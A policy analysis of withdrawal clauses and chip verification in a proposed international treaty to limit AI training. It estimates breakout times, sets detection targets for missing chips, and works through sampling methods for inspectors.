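Three lorries leaving a data centre could pass for a routine equipment replacement unless inspectors check the contents against an approved transfer. Twenty-five lorries would be harder to explain. Smugglers, however, seem to have moved much larger quantities through ordinary trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled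 chips. At about $31,000 per H100, that would buy nearly 100,000 chips, or fewer once the price includes the rest of the server. The smugglers had many months and no inspectors at the loading bay, so their success shows only that transport is not a serious obstacle.

### Getting the chips running again

At the new site, engineers must install the chips and replace any parts damaged in the move before training can start. Even clusters that haven't been moved fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and most were caused by hardware faults. A run can recover if engineers save its progress regularly and have spare parts, but engineers at a hidden site could not easily order replacements from the manufacturer.

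xAI provides a documented example of a fast build. In 2024 it put 100,000 H100s into a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in what it said was 122 days. Nvidia's chief executive said that only 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. xAI had a willing supplier and no need for secrecy. Large data centres built from the ground up usually take between one and two years, and a new grid connection can take longer.

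Judging by these cases, moving the chips and starting them up might take four to eight weeks if the building, power, cooling and network cables are ready. That allows one week for disconnection and transport and three to seven for installation, repair and testing. If nothing is ready, it might take four months to two years. Two years is probably too high an estimate for 1,000 chips, because an existing factory may already have a spare megawatt or two.

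### Breakout time and the notice period

Adding the training time gives an estimate of breakout time.

| Chips moved and run attempted | Prepared site | Unprepared site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips, 10^24 FLOP | 6–10 weeks | 4–24 months |
| 10,000 chips, 10^24 FLOP | 4–8 weeks | 4–24 months |
| 100,000 chips, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3–4 months | 6–26 months |
| 10,000 chips, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 20–21 months | 23–43 months |

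If the chips leave on the day the state gives notice and a site is ready for them, both of the smaller runs would finish within a three-month notice period, like the one in the NPT. The 100,000-chip run would finish after about three months, well within a six-month notice period. Only the attempt to match Grok 4 with 10,000 chips would outlast the MIRI draft's 12-month notice period.

An unprepared state could not finish any of these runs in three months. In six months it could finish the smaller ones if it built nearly as fast as xAI, but the 100,000-chip run would take at least that long. Unless its build was one of the slower ones, it could finish every run within twelve months except the 10,000-chip attempt at Grok 4.

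Estimates of breakout time depend on whether they start from the government's decision to break out or from its first violation. The draft treaty regulates chips, so a government could legally spend a year preparing an empty building with a large power supply, and commit its first violation only when lorries leave with the chips. Its breakout time might be 14 months from the decision, but other governments might have only six weeks to respond after the first violation.

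The government could also wait until its withdrawal takes effect before training anything. By then it would have finished moving and installing the chips, which is the slow part, and 1,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. A longer notice period gives inspectors more time to find the site, but it also gives an unprepared state more time to build one.

Moving 100,000 H100s would give the state its fastest route to a frontier model but would also be the hardest to hide, since it would involve about 1,600 tonnes of servers, 250 lorries and a new site drawing at least 130 MW. Covertly relocating 1,000 or 10,000 chips is more plausible, but the state would then depend on better algorithms or an existing model to make up for its small stock.

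### A detection target for chips

The IAEA faced a similar problem when it had to decide how much missing nuclear material its inspectors should be able to detect. Its *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that inspectors lost track of in Iran is about ten significant quantities.

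The IAEA also sets *timeliness goals* for how soon inspectors should detect such a loss. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into parts for a weapon.

A comparable quantity for chips is the number needed to finish a training run within a fixed time, found by solving the training-time formula for the number of chips.

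| Activity | In 1 month | In 3 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of an existing model, 10^23 FLOP | 39 | 13 | 3 |
| New model at the draft's limit, 10^24 FLOP | 390 | 130 | 32 |
| New model on the scale of Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 190,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 |

The range is too wide to set a target by arithmetic alone. A target of three chips would be impossible to enforce, and the draft treaty already leaves sets of up to 16 chips unmonitored. A target of 16,000 would fail to account for algorithmic progress and existing models.

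No treaty or inspectorate has set a figure, but a reasonable starting point would be to detect the loss of 1,000 H100-equivalents within one month. In a year, 1,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 30 times the draft's limit for a new model, 300 times its limit for further training, and somewhat more than the estimated total for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. If inspectors miss a loss of that size when the chips leave, they may not be able to find the chips later.

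The one-month detection limit follows from the breakout estimate. A prepared state would need six to ten weeks to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP with 1,000 chips, so detection after a month would leave other governments two to six weeks to respond. The draft requires each state to update its chip register only every 90 days, so the register alone could not meet the one-month limit. Inspectors would also need cameras, seals or counts between updates.

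The 1,000-chip target would be demanding. A thousand chips is about 0.06 per cent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped Google AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch, so 1,000 is little more than an hour's shipments. The target would also have to fall over time unless the research restrictions worked. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, about 330 chips would be as useful after one year as 1,000 were at the start, and about 110 after two.

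### Is a small loss harmless?

Judged by the training table, losing 100 chips looks trivial, because they would take 160 years to repeat the Grok 4 run. The chips that stay behind would be a much larger danger if the state seized them. Epoch AI estimates that one data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete the same run in just over eight days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027.

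Other governments could cut off, disable or attack the withdrawing state's declared facilities, while a hidden stock of chips might survive. If the exit clause worked and the state lost everything in those facilities, 1,000 hidden chips could become most of its remaining computing capacity.

The effect of losing chips from custody also depends on how many the state has already hidden. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If a state already had 9,000 hidden chips when the treaty began, another 1,000 would shorten its training runs by only a tenth. A state with none could use those 1,000 to break the draft's main limit in 12 days. A target for limiting losses from custody is therefore much less useful if the first count missed a large stock.

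The treaty can work only if losing a few chips is not decisive. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to train superintelligence, a single H100 could do it in 28 hours, and no inspectorate could keep track of every chip in the world. The drafters accepted that some losses are tolerable when they left small sets of chips unmonitored. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes its own thresholds as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough, so inspectors could not certify that 100 missing chips were safe.

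Losses of a few dozen chips are therefore unlikely to be decisive on their own, but inspectors would have to keep a running total across facilities. A hundred chips missing from each of ten facilities would give a state the same 1,000 chips as a convoy of three lorries, though no single loss would be large enough to raise the alarm.

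## Writing the withdrawal clause and closing its gaps

A target of detecting 1,000 missing chips within a month is of little use if a departing state can move them without breaking the treaty or veto the inspection that would find them. Both depend on the withdrawal clause and on the treaty's rules about votes, inspections and transfers, all of which drafters can change before signature. Once a state has given notice, it may be too late to change them, because amendments to the MIRI draft need the agreement of every Executive Council member, which could include the departing state.

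### What treaty law already provides

Where a treaty has no rule of its own, governments rely on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, although it accepts many of the provisions as customary law.

Article 70 of the convention releases a departing state from its obligations only when its withdrawal takes effect. Rights and obligations that arose before then survive, according to the English text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987). A state that hid chips in the third month of its notice period would therefore still be responsible for hiding them after it left. The MIRI draft provides no court to hear the claim, so other governments would mainly use the violation to justify sanctions or a demand for the chips. Article 70 applies unless a treaty provides otherwise, so drafters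 can also write duties that continue after a state withdraws.

If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that members cannot leave unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that leaves on either ground must give at least 12 months' notice.

Article 60 offers a way around the notice period. If one member commits a serious breach that radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own obligations. It must notify the others and give them three months to object, except in cases of special urgency, but a government alleging a secret superintelligence project would call the case urgent. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and suspended its obligations at the same time, citing Russian violations. Russia later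 suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and alleged American non-compliance (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

Rivals that distrust each other would be tempted to leave a compute treaty by suspending it. Article XV of the MIRI draft, the withdrawal clause, does not mention suspension. One added sentence could close this gap by keeping inspection and custody duties in force during any suspension, regardless of who breached the treaty first. The rule would hurt an honest state whose rival really was cheating, because the honest state's chips would stay locked up while the rival trained a model. Governments that doubt the inspectorate would oppose the rule for that reason. A fairer version would give the complaining state an immediate inspection of the accused state in exchange.

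Under Article 68, a state may revoke its notice before it takes effect. The article does not mention suspending a notice, and North Korea relied on a suspension to claim a one-day exit. A compute treaty could provide that a suspended notice lapses and that any later withdrawal requires a new 12-month notice. This would have almost no drawbacks, although a government that wanted to keep a notice close to taking effect as a bargaining threat would resist it.

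### How long the notice period should be

| Treaty | What it restricts | Notice | Other exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons | 3 months | Statement of extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | 90 days | Statement of extraordinary events |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet missiles of intermediate range | 6 months | Statement of extraordinary events |
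| Outer Space Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, among other things | 1 year | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | All nuclear weapons | 12 months | A state in an armed conflict stays bound until it ends |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Warships | 2 years | No reason needed |
| MIRI draft | AI training and chips | 12 months | Removal or disabling of chips |
| Finke's proposal | AI training | 4 months | Extraordinary events |

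Finke lists six months for the NPT, but Article X of that treaty requires three.

Finke sets the notice period at four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre. The country was previously far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country, and the fastest data centre of this kind so far took about four months to build. The notice period is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau analysed.

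Scher and colleagues at MIRI chose 12 months to leave ample time for dismantling the departing state's AI capacity. That protects the states that stay, whereas Finke's shorter period protects the state that wants to leave. A government could reasonably want the short period for itself and the long one for its rival, which makes the length hard to negotiate.

A longer notice period also helps only if the treaty provides for action during it. On 1,000 chips, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 12 days. Even if moving the chips to a prepared site and installing them took another four to eight weeks, the state would finish the run before even the shortest notice period in the table ended.

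### What Article XV requires

The clause borrows its grounds for leaving from nuclear treaties. A state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have put its supreme interests at risk, and it alone makes that judgment. It gives notice to the technical body, but unlike the NPT, the clause does not require it to say what the events were or to inform the UN Security Council. Adding both duties would be easy and would give other governments stated reasons to respond to during the notice period, though a state whose real reason is a wish to build superintelligence would object.

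During the 12 months, the state must cooperate with efforts to certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must either remove from its territory or, under supervision, permanently disable all covered chip clusters and other assets that could help create superintelligence, such as advanced chipmaking equipment. Anything it removes must go to a place under control that the Executive Council has approved. After leaving, the state can still face sanctions and force if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

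Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The NPT lets a withdrawing state keep its reactors, and the INF Treaty did not require one to hand over its missile factories.

An earlier version of the clause, on the website If Anyone Builds It, required the chips to be transferred to control approved by the inspectorate. The later version instead requires approval from the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. If the United States or China were leaving, it could apparently reject every proposed destination until the year ran out. Restoring the earlier wording would prevent this, but both governments would probably object to losing their say over where the other's chips end up.

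### Chips can still move after notice

Article XV sets no timetable for removal, so a state could keep every cluster running for eleven months and still claim that it meant to comply. Moving all the chips in the last month would then be chaotic. A million H100s in eight-chip servers would fill about 2,500 lorries, which is about seven a day over a year but 83 a day over 30 days.

The removal would itself provide cover for diverting chips. The three lorries needed to carry 1,000 chips would be much easier to hide among 2,500 authorised lorries than at a data centre on an ordinary day. This is a reason to disable chips before they leave the building, so that a stolen load is worthless.

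Staged removal would set a deadline for each step. The treaty might require the state to power down and seal its largest clusters within 30 days, then remove or destroy half its chips by the sixth month and the rest by the tenth. Sealing should come first because it is reversible. A state may revoke its notice until the last day, and it has less reason to do so if inspectors have already destroyed its chips. But sealed chips still work, so the state could seize them.

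The main drawback of staging is economic. Hospitals, banks and software companies would lose AI services months before the withdrawal took effect. Cloud companies, their customers and the chips' owners would lobby against early dates. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government can take private property for public purposes only if it pays compensation. At 2025 prices, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion. A fund that members pay into when they join could cover part of the compensation and remove one excuse for delay.

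The ordinary transfer rules also continue during the notice period. Under Article V, a state must tell the technical body about a planned transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval, but it may make an emergency transfer for safety or security reasons and report it "as soon as practicable". A government that expects an attack on its data centres could use this exception to disperse thousands of chips, and inspectors would have to find out afterwards whether its report was complete.

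Giving notice does not stop a state from buying chips either. Article VI presumes that sales between members will be approved, and a departing state remains a member for 12 months. The Executive Council must agree to each sale of chipmaking machines after assessing the risk that the buyer will divert them or withdraw, but the draft has no such test for chips.

An immediate freeze would deal with both problems. From the day of notice, no chip could enter the country, and none could leave a declared facility except under escort as part of the removal. The emergency exception would cover only cases such as fire or flood, with inspectors present. Operators could no longer replace failed hardware, so their services would gradually deteriorate, and chip exporters would immediately lose a customer. The departing government would also have a serious objection, because the freeze would keep its chips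 at locations that every potential attacker knows. Other members could respond by promising not to attack frozen facilities while inspectors have full access, but the draft contains no such promise.

Neither the freeze nor the removal would cover small sets of chips unless "ASI-enabling assets" in Article XV is read broadly enough to include them. Sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents may stay outside declared facilities as long as nobody pools them, networks them or uses them for prohibited training. Those conditions end when the state leaves, and it could then combine 63 lawful sets of 16 into a cluster of just over 1,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues do not expect many chips to remain outside declared facilities after the first count, but they mention registering every chip and sale as a stricter option.

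The treaty could require such a register from the day of notice. Universities and small companies would bear most of the burden and would oppose the requirement. The head of the technical body could also lower the 16-chip threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the change needs the Executive Council's approval, which a departing member could refuse.

### Leaving without a certificate

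Inspectors are supposed to certify that the state cannot build dangerous AI, but the state can leave without the certificate. If inspectors still cannot account for 5,000 chips on the last day of the notice period, the withdrawal takes effect anyway. The state could argue that Article 70 has released it from any further duty to remove hardware. The other parties could reply that the duty arose while the treaty was in force and so survives, but the treaty text should settle this explicitly.

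A stronger clause would end membership after 12 months or on certification, whichever comes later. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a partial precedent, since a state fighting a war when its notice runs out remains bound until the war is over. No state has used that clause, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so the precedent does not show that a great power would accept such a condition.

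The certificate would need an achievable standard. The draft requires inspectors to establish that the state will be "unable" to train or deploy dangerous systems. No country could meet that requirement if it is read literally, because three H100s can reach the draft's limit for further training of an existing model in a year. A workable test would set a quantity, for example that inspectors can account for all but 1,000 H100-equivalents of the state's recorded stock.

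A conditional exit would also let rivals keep a state in the treaty by never agreeing that it had met the conditions. To prevent this, the technical body could issue the certificate without a Council vote, list any discrepancies within a fixed time, and extend membership by no more than one more year. Legislatures that guard their power to leave treaties would still oppose a conditional exit, and a determined government would leave anyway. The benefit would then be mostly legal, because that government would remain in breach and the other members could still demand inspections instead of having to choose between watching from outside and using force.

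### A Council member can block its own inspection

Article III requires consensus for all proactive decisions of the Executive Council and does not exclude a member from decisions about itself. Article X requires that consensus for every challenge inspection. Either of the two founding members could therefore give notice of withdrawal, move chips to a warehouse and veto an inspection of the warehouse. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

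The other side could still gather some evidence despite the veto. The United States and China each run independent verification efforts, and all members may use satellites and other intelligence methods without asking the Council. But a satellite can only raise suspicion about a warehouse, and someone has to go inside and read the serial numbers to confirm which chips it holds.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention puts the burden on those who want to stop an inspection. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accused state nor the accuser votes. That rule is better, and it prevents an accused state from protecting itself from inspection, although no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first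 25 years.

Copying this recusal rule into the MIRI draft creates a problem while the Council has only two members. If the United States were leaving and had to recuse itself, China alone would decide whether to inspect American sites, and the reverse would apply if China were leaving. Neither government is likely to sign on those terms. Enlarging the Council, which the draft allows, would help. Alternatively, the treaty could require the remaining members to get the agreement of the technical body's head or of a small panel from third countries. Washington and Beijing would both see this as a loss of control. It is probably the hardest repair to negotiate, but it is also the most important one if either country leaves.

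Inspectors already have continuous access to declared facilities, but the limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory would hamper a search for chips hidden elsewhere. If intelligence agencies had listed 200 equally plausible buildings and the chips were in one of them, 20 inspections would have a one in ten chance of finding the chips. The treaty could lift the limit for the notice period, or raise it after each discovery of undeclared chips. Armed forces and companies with trade secrets would oppose a higher limit, because foreign inspectors would see more sites unrelated to AI.

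Both the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection must approve the inspectors. The technical body keeps lists of approved people, which should speed up this step, but the draft does not stop a departing state from removing names. Freezing the list on the day the state gives notice of withdrawal would solve this. The state would then lose the right to reject someone it later suspected of spying, so its security services would want it to be allowed a few objections after that date.

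The timing rules are better. The state must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call for an inspection. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Such a watch would have helped during Iraq's three-day refusal at Abu Ghraib. But it begins only when the Council has called for the inspection, so a member that can delay the call can use the time to clear the building. Letting the technical body post observers at the gates as soon as a member requests an inspection would remove this advantage. The drawback is that a false accusation could disrupt a legitimate business for days, and site owners would want compensation.

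The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including inspection results. If either were withdrawing, it would therefore also know which discrepancies inspectors had noticed and which they had missed. Withholding information about the departing state from that state would fix this, but the American and Chinese intelligence services would dislike any exception to a rule that makes them willing to trust the inspectorate.

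The Council also adopts the technical body's budget by consensus, and its members pay for it. A state leaving the treaty could block the budget for the year in which inspectors need to search its territory. To prevent this, the treaty could renew the previous budget automatically and require each member's last annual payment to be held in advance. The expense would be modest, and mainly finance ministries would resist it.

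### Models from nuclear withdrawal

North Korea's departure prompted several proposals for stricter withdrawal terms. In 2004 France proposed that a state leaving the NPT should freeze the nuclear equipment it had bought abroad for civilian use, and then dismantle or return it. The European Union argued that material and plants developed for peaceful purposes should remain under safeguards after a state left. A standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. Some non-aligned states objected that stricter terms would rewrite the right to withdraw without amending the treaty, and states did not agree on any of the proposals at the 2005 NPT review conference.

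The Security Council took up several of these ideas in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in September 2009. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It encouraged exporters to reserve the right to reclaim nuclear material and equipment if the buyer withdraws, and urged them to require that safeguards on those exports continue if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement. The export terms are recommendations, so each supplier decides whether to write them into its contracts.

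Return clauses would suit AI chips in one respect, because a few companies supply most of them. A government could license exports on condition that the buyer returns the chips within 60 days of giving notice of withdrawal. The clause would work best against a country that depends on imports. It would not cover chips that the United States buys from its own companies, and it would have less effect each year on China, where developers increasingly use domestic chips. Exporters would worry about losing customers to suppliers with easier terms, so all the main suppliers would have to adopt the clause together.

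Safeguards that continue after withdrawal would also cover domestic chips. The treaty could require any chip declared during membership to stay under monitoring for a fixed time, even if its owner's government leaves. Five years might be enough, since Scher and colleagues put the working life of AI chips at only a few years. An expiry date would make the duty easier to accept than permanent safeguards on plutonium. But a state that leaves to escape inspection will not welcome inspectors afterwards, so the clause would mainly help with a government that left for other reasons and wanted to reassure its neighbours. Article XV is already supposed to leave no covered clusters in the country, so in practice the clause would be a fallback for chips that the state had failed to remove.

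A commitment like the Security Council's to take up a notice without delay would be easy to copy, but its effect would be limited because the United States and China both have vetoes in the Council as well.

### Would strict exit terms backfire?

The best reason for strict withdrawal terms is that membership gives a state access to chips. The draft gives sales to members a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Without strict terms, a government could join, build up its chips and chip factories, and leave with both. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about the factories, which can produce chips for many years. They also fear that one withdrawal would start a race, because other states might follow to avoid falling behind.

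The same terms might keep states from joining. A government deciding whether to sign has to accept that a later government could leave only by giving up its covered AI chips and its most advanced chip factories. This may not matter much to a small country that imports its chips, since refusing to join would also cut off its supply. The treaty cannot work without the United States and China, but they would give up the most by signing because they have the strongest industries and could do the most on their own.

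Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. He expects them to reach the point of violating it quickly if other members cannot switch off their chips remotely, because the main penalty for cheating would be loss of reputation. He also expects governments to reassess the risks and benefits of AI faster than those of most other technologies, which makes a lawful way out more valuable. His argument is based on incentives rather than evidence from broken treaties, but it is consistent with the risk that a state facing confiscation will hide its chips.

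However, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because states have used such clauses controversially. A state could still try to leave by claiming a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, and Finke thinks the most likely ground would be an outsider catching up. More seriously, a government with no lawful exit has no reason to announce its departure, so the other members would lose the warning that a notice period provides.

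Scher and colleagues think the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal, but concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They call many of the numbers in their draft guesses and say it uses only minimal methods of deterrence. For governments that want more, they suggest shutdown mechanisms that each side could use on the other's clusters, chips that run only with continuing permission from several countries, or moving important facilities to third countries that could confiscate them. The last option would make a departing state's consent less important, but would expose the host country to pressure from both sides.

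The objection that should most influence the drafting is that a state could prepare in secret. A freeze that begins on the day of notice gives a state a reason to move its chips the week before. Staged removal has the same weakness, and a stricter schedule strengthens the incentive. Terms that apply throughout membership avoid this problem. Recusal, return clauses and a ban on unreported emergency transfers would be the same before and after notice, so a state would gain nothing by delaying its announcement.

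Drafters should therefore put as much as possible into the permanent rules and keep the additional duties after notice few and quick to carry out. The freeze still seems worth having, because without it a departing state could keep importing chips for a year. Conditional exit is harder to justify. It would add little protection against a government prepared to walk out, and it might stop the United States or China from signing.

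Finke's broader proposal would avoid some of these problems by ending the whole agreement after five years unless the members extend it by two more. A government that dislikes the treaty might then wait for it to expire instead of withdrawing. But everyone would know the end date in advance, and Finke warns that developers could spend the time before it preparing to expand. A state could also move its chips in the final months without giving notice, so a freeze or removal duty tied to withdrawal would never begin. The agreement would need the same custody rules for its last year as for a member's departure.

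## Counting chips and guarding facilities through the notice period

Inspectors can show that chips have left custody only if they know what was there before, so most of their work comes before anyone gives notice. They help establish an inventory, check that the listed chips exist and are genuine, seal and watch the buildings, and control everything that leaves. When a state announces its withdrawal, they count again, and then must keep the record unbroken until the state has given up its chips or left the treaty.

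Scher and Thiergart think that a chip registry, random physical checks, cameras and guarded perimeters would be technically feasible today, though governments would find it hard to accept the access inspectors need. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because an AI chip that has gone missing is hard to tell from other computers at a distance.

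### The first inventory

Article V of the MIRI draft gives each state 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find its covered chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register must give the location, type and quantity of the chips and the connections between them. It must also give serial numbers or other unique identifiers, but only "where available". The state must then update it at least every 90 days.

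The words "where available" allow for chips that have no identifier. Inspectors can count such chips in a room but cannot tell whether they counted the same ones in another building last week. They could solve this by attaching their own tamper-evident tags, during the first count, to any chip or server without an identifier.

Other rules in Article V make the buildings easier to inspect. States should try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, and the technical body can tell a state to move its chips to fewer sites. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

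Scher and colleagues also consider doing the inventory in stages. States would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest sites are, so inspectors could start with the declarations that are easiest to check. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of smaller clusters would have longer to hide them.

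A state writes its own register and may lie in it. Baker argues that declarations are useful even then, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA included the discrepancy in a report that concluded Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. For chips, inspectors could compare a state's register with the sales records of Nvidia, server makers and cloud companies.

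### Chips that never reach the register

Smuggling shows how large the initial error could be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's.

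Epoch AI reached its total by combining two estimates. One starts from indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains, and the other from the number of sellers in China and the quantities they handle. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of them. The rest of the total depends largely on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The total is therefore very uncertain, but even its lowest estimate is 290 times the 1,000-chip loss inspectors would be trying to detect.

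If China joined a treaty and declared only the chips with legal purchase records, inspectors could find every registered chip at every later count and still not know about the smuggled ones. This could happen without the government's involvement, because companies that bought smuggled chips might keep quiet to protect their suppliers or avoid American sanctions. An amnesty for owners who declare such chips during the first 120 days would give them a reason to come forward, although the United States would have to accept that some buyers kept their smuggled chips.

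What inspectors find also depends on whether they build their register from import records or from a count of the processors on site. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Inspectors who relied on a count would list those 86,000 and find nothing wrong, whereas import records would lead them to ask about the other 50,000 or so. The gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing processors reached China.

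### Sampling the register

Once a register exists, inspectors can test it without examining every chip. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing. A single random check then has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding the chip in place. If inspectors make *n* independent checks, the probability that every chip is in place is (1 − *f*)^n, so the probability of finding at least one missing is:

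1 − (1 − *f*)^n

To be 95 per cent confident of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need about 300 checks if 1 per cent of the chips are missing and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are missing. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks is three divided by the missing fraction. The table applies this rule to a loss of 1,000 chips.

| Chips on the register | Share missing if 1,000 are gone | Checks for 95% confidence |
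|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The same loss is harder to detect in a larger stock. Epoch AI's percentages imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 22 million worldwide. Inspectors would need about 6,000 checks to detect the loss of 1,000 chips from a Chinese register of that size, and probably several times as many for an American one. They would have to repeat the sample every month to meet a one-month detection target.

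Inspectors must draw the sample from the register, not from the chips in the racks. Suppose a hall should hold 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. If inspectors pick 300 chips from the racks, they won't detect the loss, because they can only pick chips that are still there. If they pick 300 entries from the register and ask staff to produce those chips, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. Picking from the racks is still useful for finding chips that the state never listed, and Baker would have inspectors do both.

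Inspectors also have to choose the entries themselves and reveal them only on arrival. Staff who know the list in advance can make sure those chips are present, and staff who have a day to respond can fetch them from somewhere else. Operators might also claim that a requested chip has just left for another site. To address this, Baker proposes making each facility keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them on.

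The checks must cover all the sites. Suppose a million chips are divided equally among 100 facilities, and 1,000 are missing from one of them. If inspectors make 300 checks at each of ten randomly chosen facilities, they have only a one in ten chance of visiting the right one. If they spread the same 3,000 checks across all the facilities, making 30 at each, they have about a 96 per cent chance of discovering that a chip is missing. They should also visit the sites at about the same time, so that nobody can move chips from an unvisited building to one where inspectors are due.

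Inspectors also need to account for newer chips being more powerful. A loss of 1,000 H100-equivalents might be only 400 new chips, which would take about 7,500 checks to detect among a million chips. Inspectors can avoid most of the extra checks by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its computing capacity. The fraction *f* then refers to missing capacity, and 3,000 checks are again enough for a stock of a million H100-equivalents.

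The formula assumes the register was correct to begin with. If 0.1 per cent of a million entries were clerical errors, 3,000 checks would turn up about three discrepancies even if nobody had moved a chip. After a diversion of 1,000 chips, inspectors would expect to find about six. If they raised the alarm whenever they found six or more, they would catch the diversion only about 55 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in about 8 per cent of months with no diversion. A departing government could also blame real losses on old mistakes. Inspectors should therefore clear up every discrepancy soon after the first count, while the government still wants the treaty to work.

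### Why a serial label is not enough

A correct serial number may do little to prove that inspectors have found the right server, because the label can be moved to another machine. In a criminal case involving servers made by the American company Supermicro, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent real servers to China and put thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses in South-East Asia (Fortune, 2026). Before a check by the US Commerce Department in December 2025, two of the people involved allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on replicas, which they then repacked in the manufacturer's boxes (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

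One of the two, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts covering export-control evasion, smuggling, deceiving the US authorities and obstructing justice, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026). His plea does not establish every detail of the indictment. But private brokers apparently thought replicas and moved stickers would satisfy official inspectors, and a government could make much better replicas.

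Inspectors therefore need to test some of the hardware as well as read its label. They could weigh a server, open its case or X-ray it to check that it isn't empty. They could also time a chip as it runs a known calculation. A dummy would produce no answer, and an older chip with a new label would take too long. A cryptographic key inside each chip could help inspectors identify it remotely, if engineers can protect the key from extraction.

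The sampling formula applies separately to each kind of test. If inspectors read 3,000 labels but run the timed calculation on only 300 chips, they have a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 0.1 per cent of the stock is missing, but only about a 26 per cent chance of noticing if the state has replaced the same number of chips with convincing dummies.

### Seals, cameras and gates

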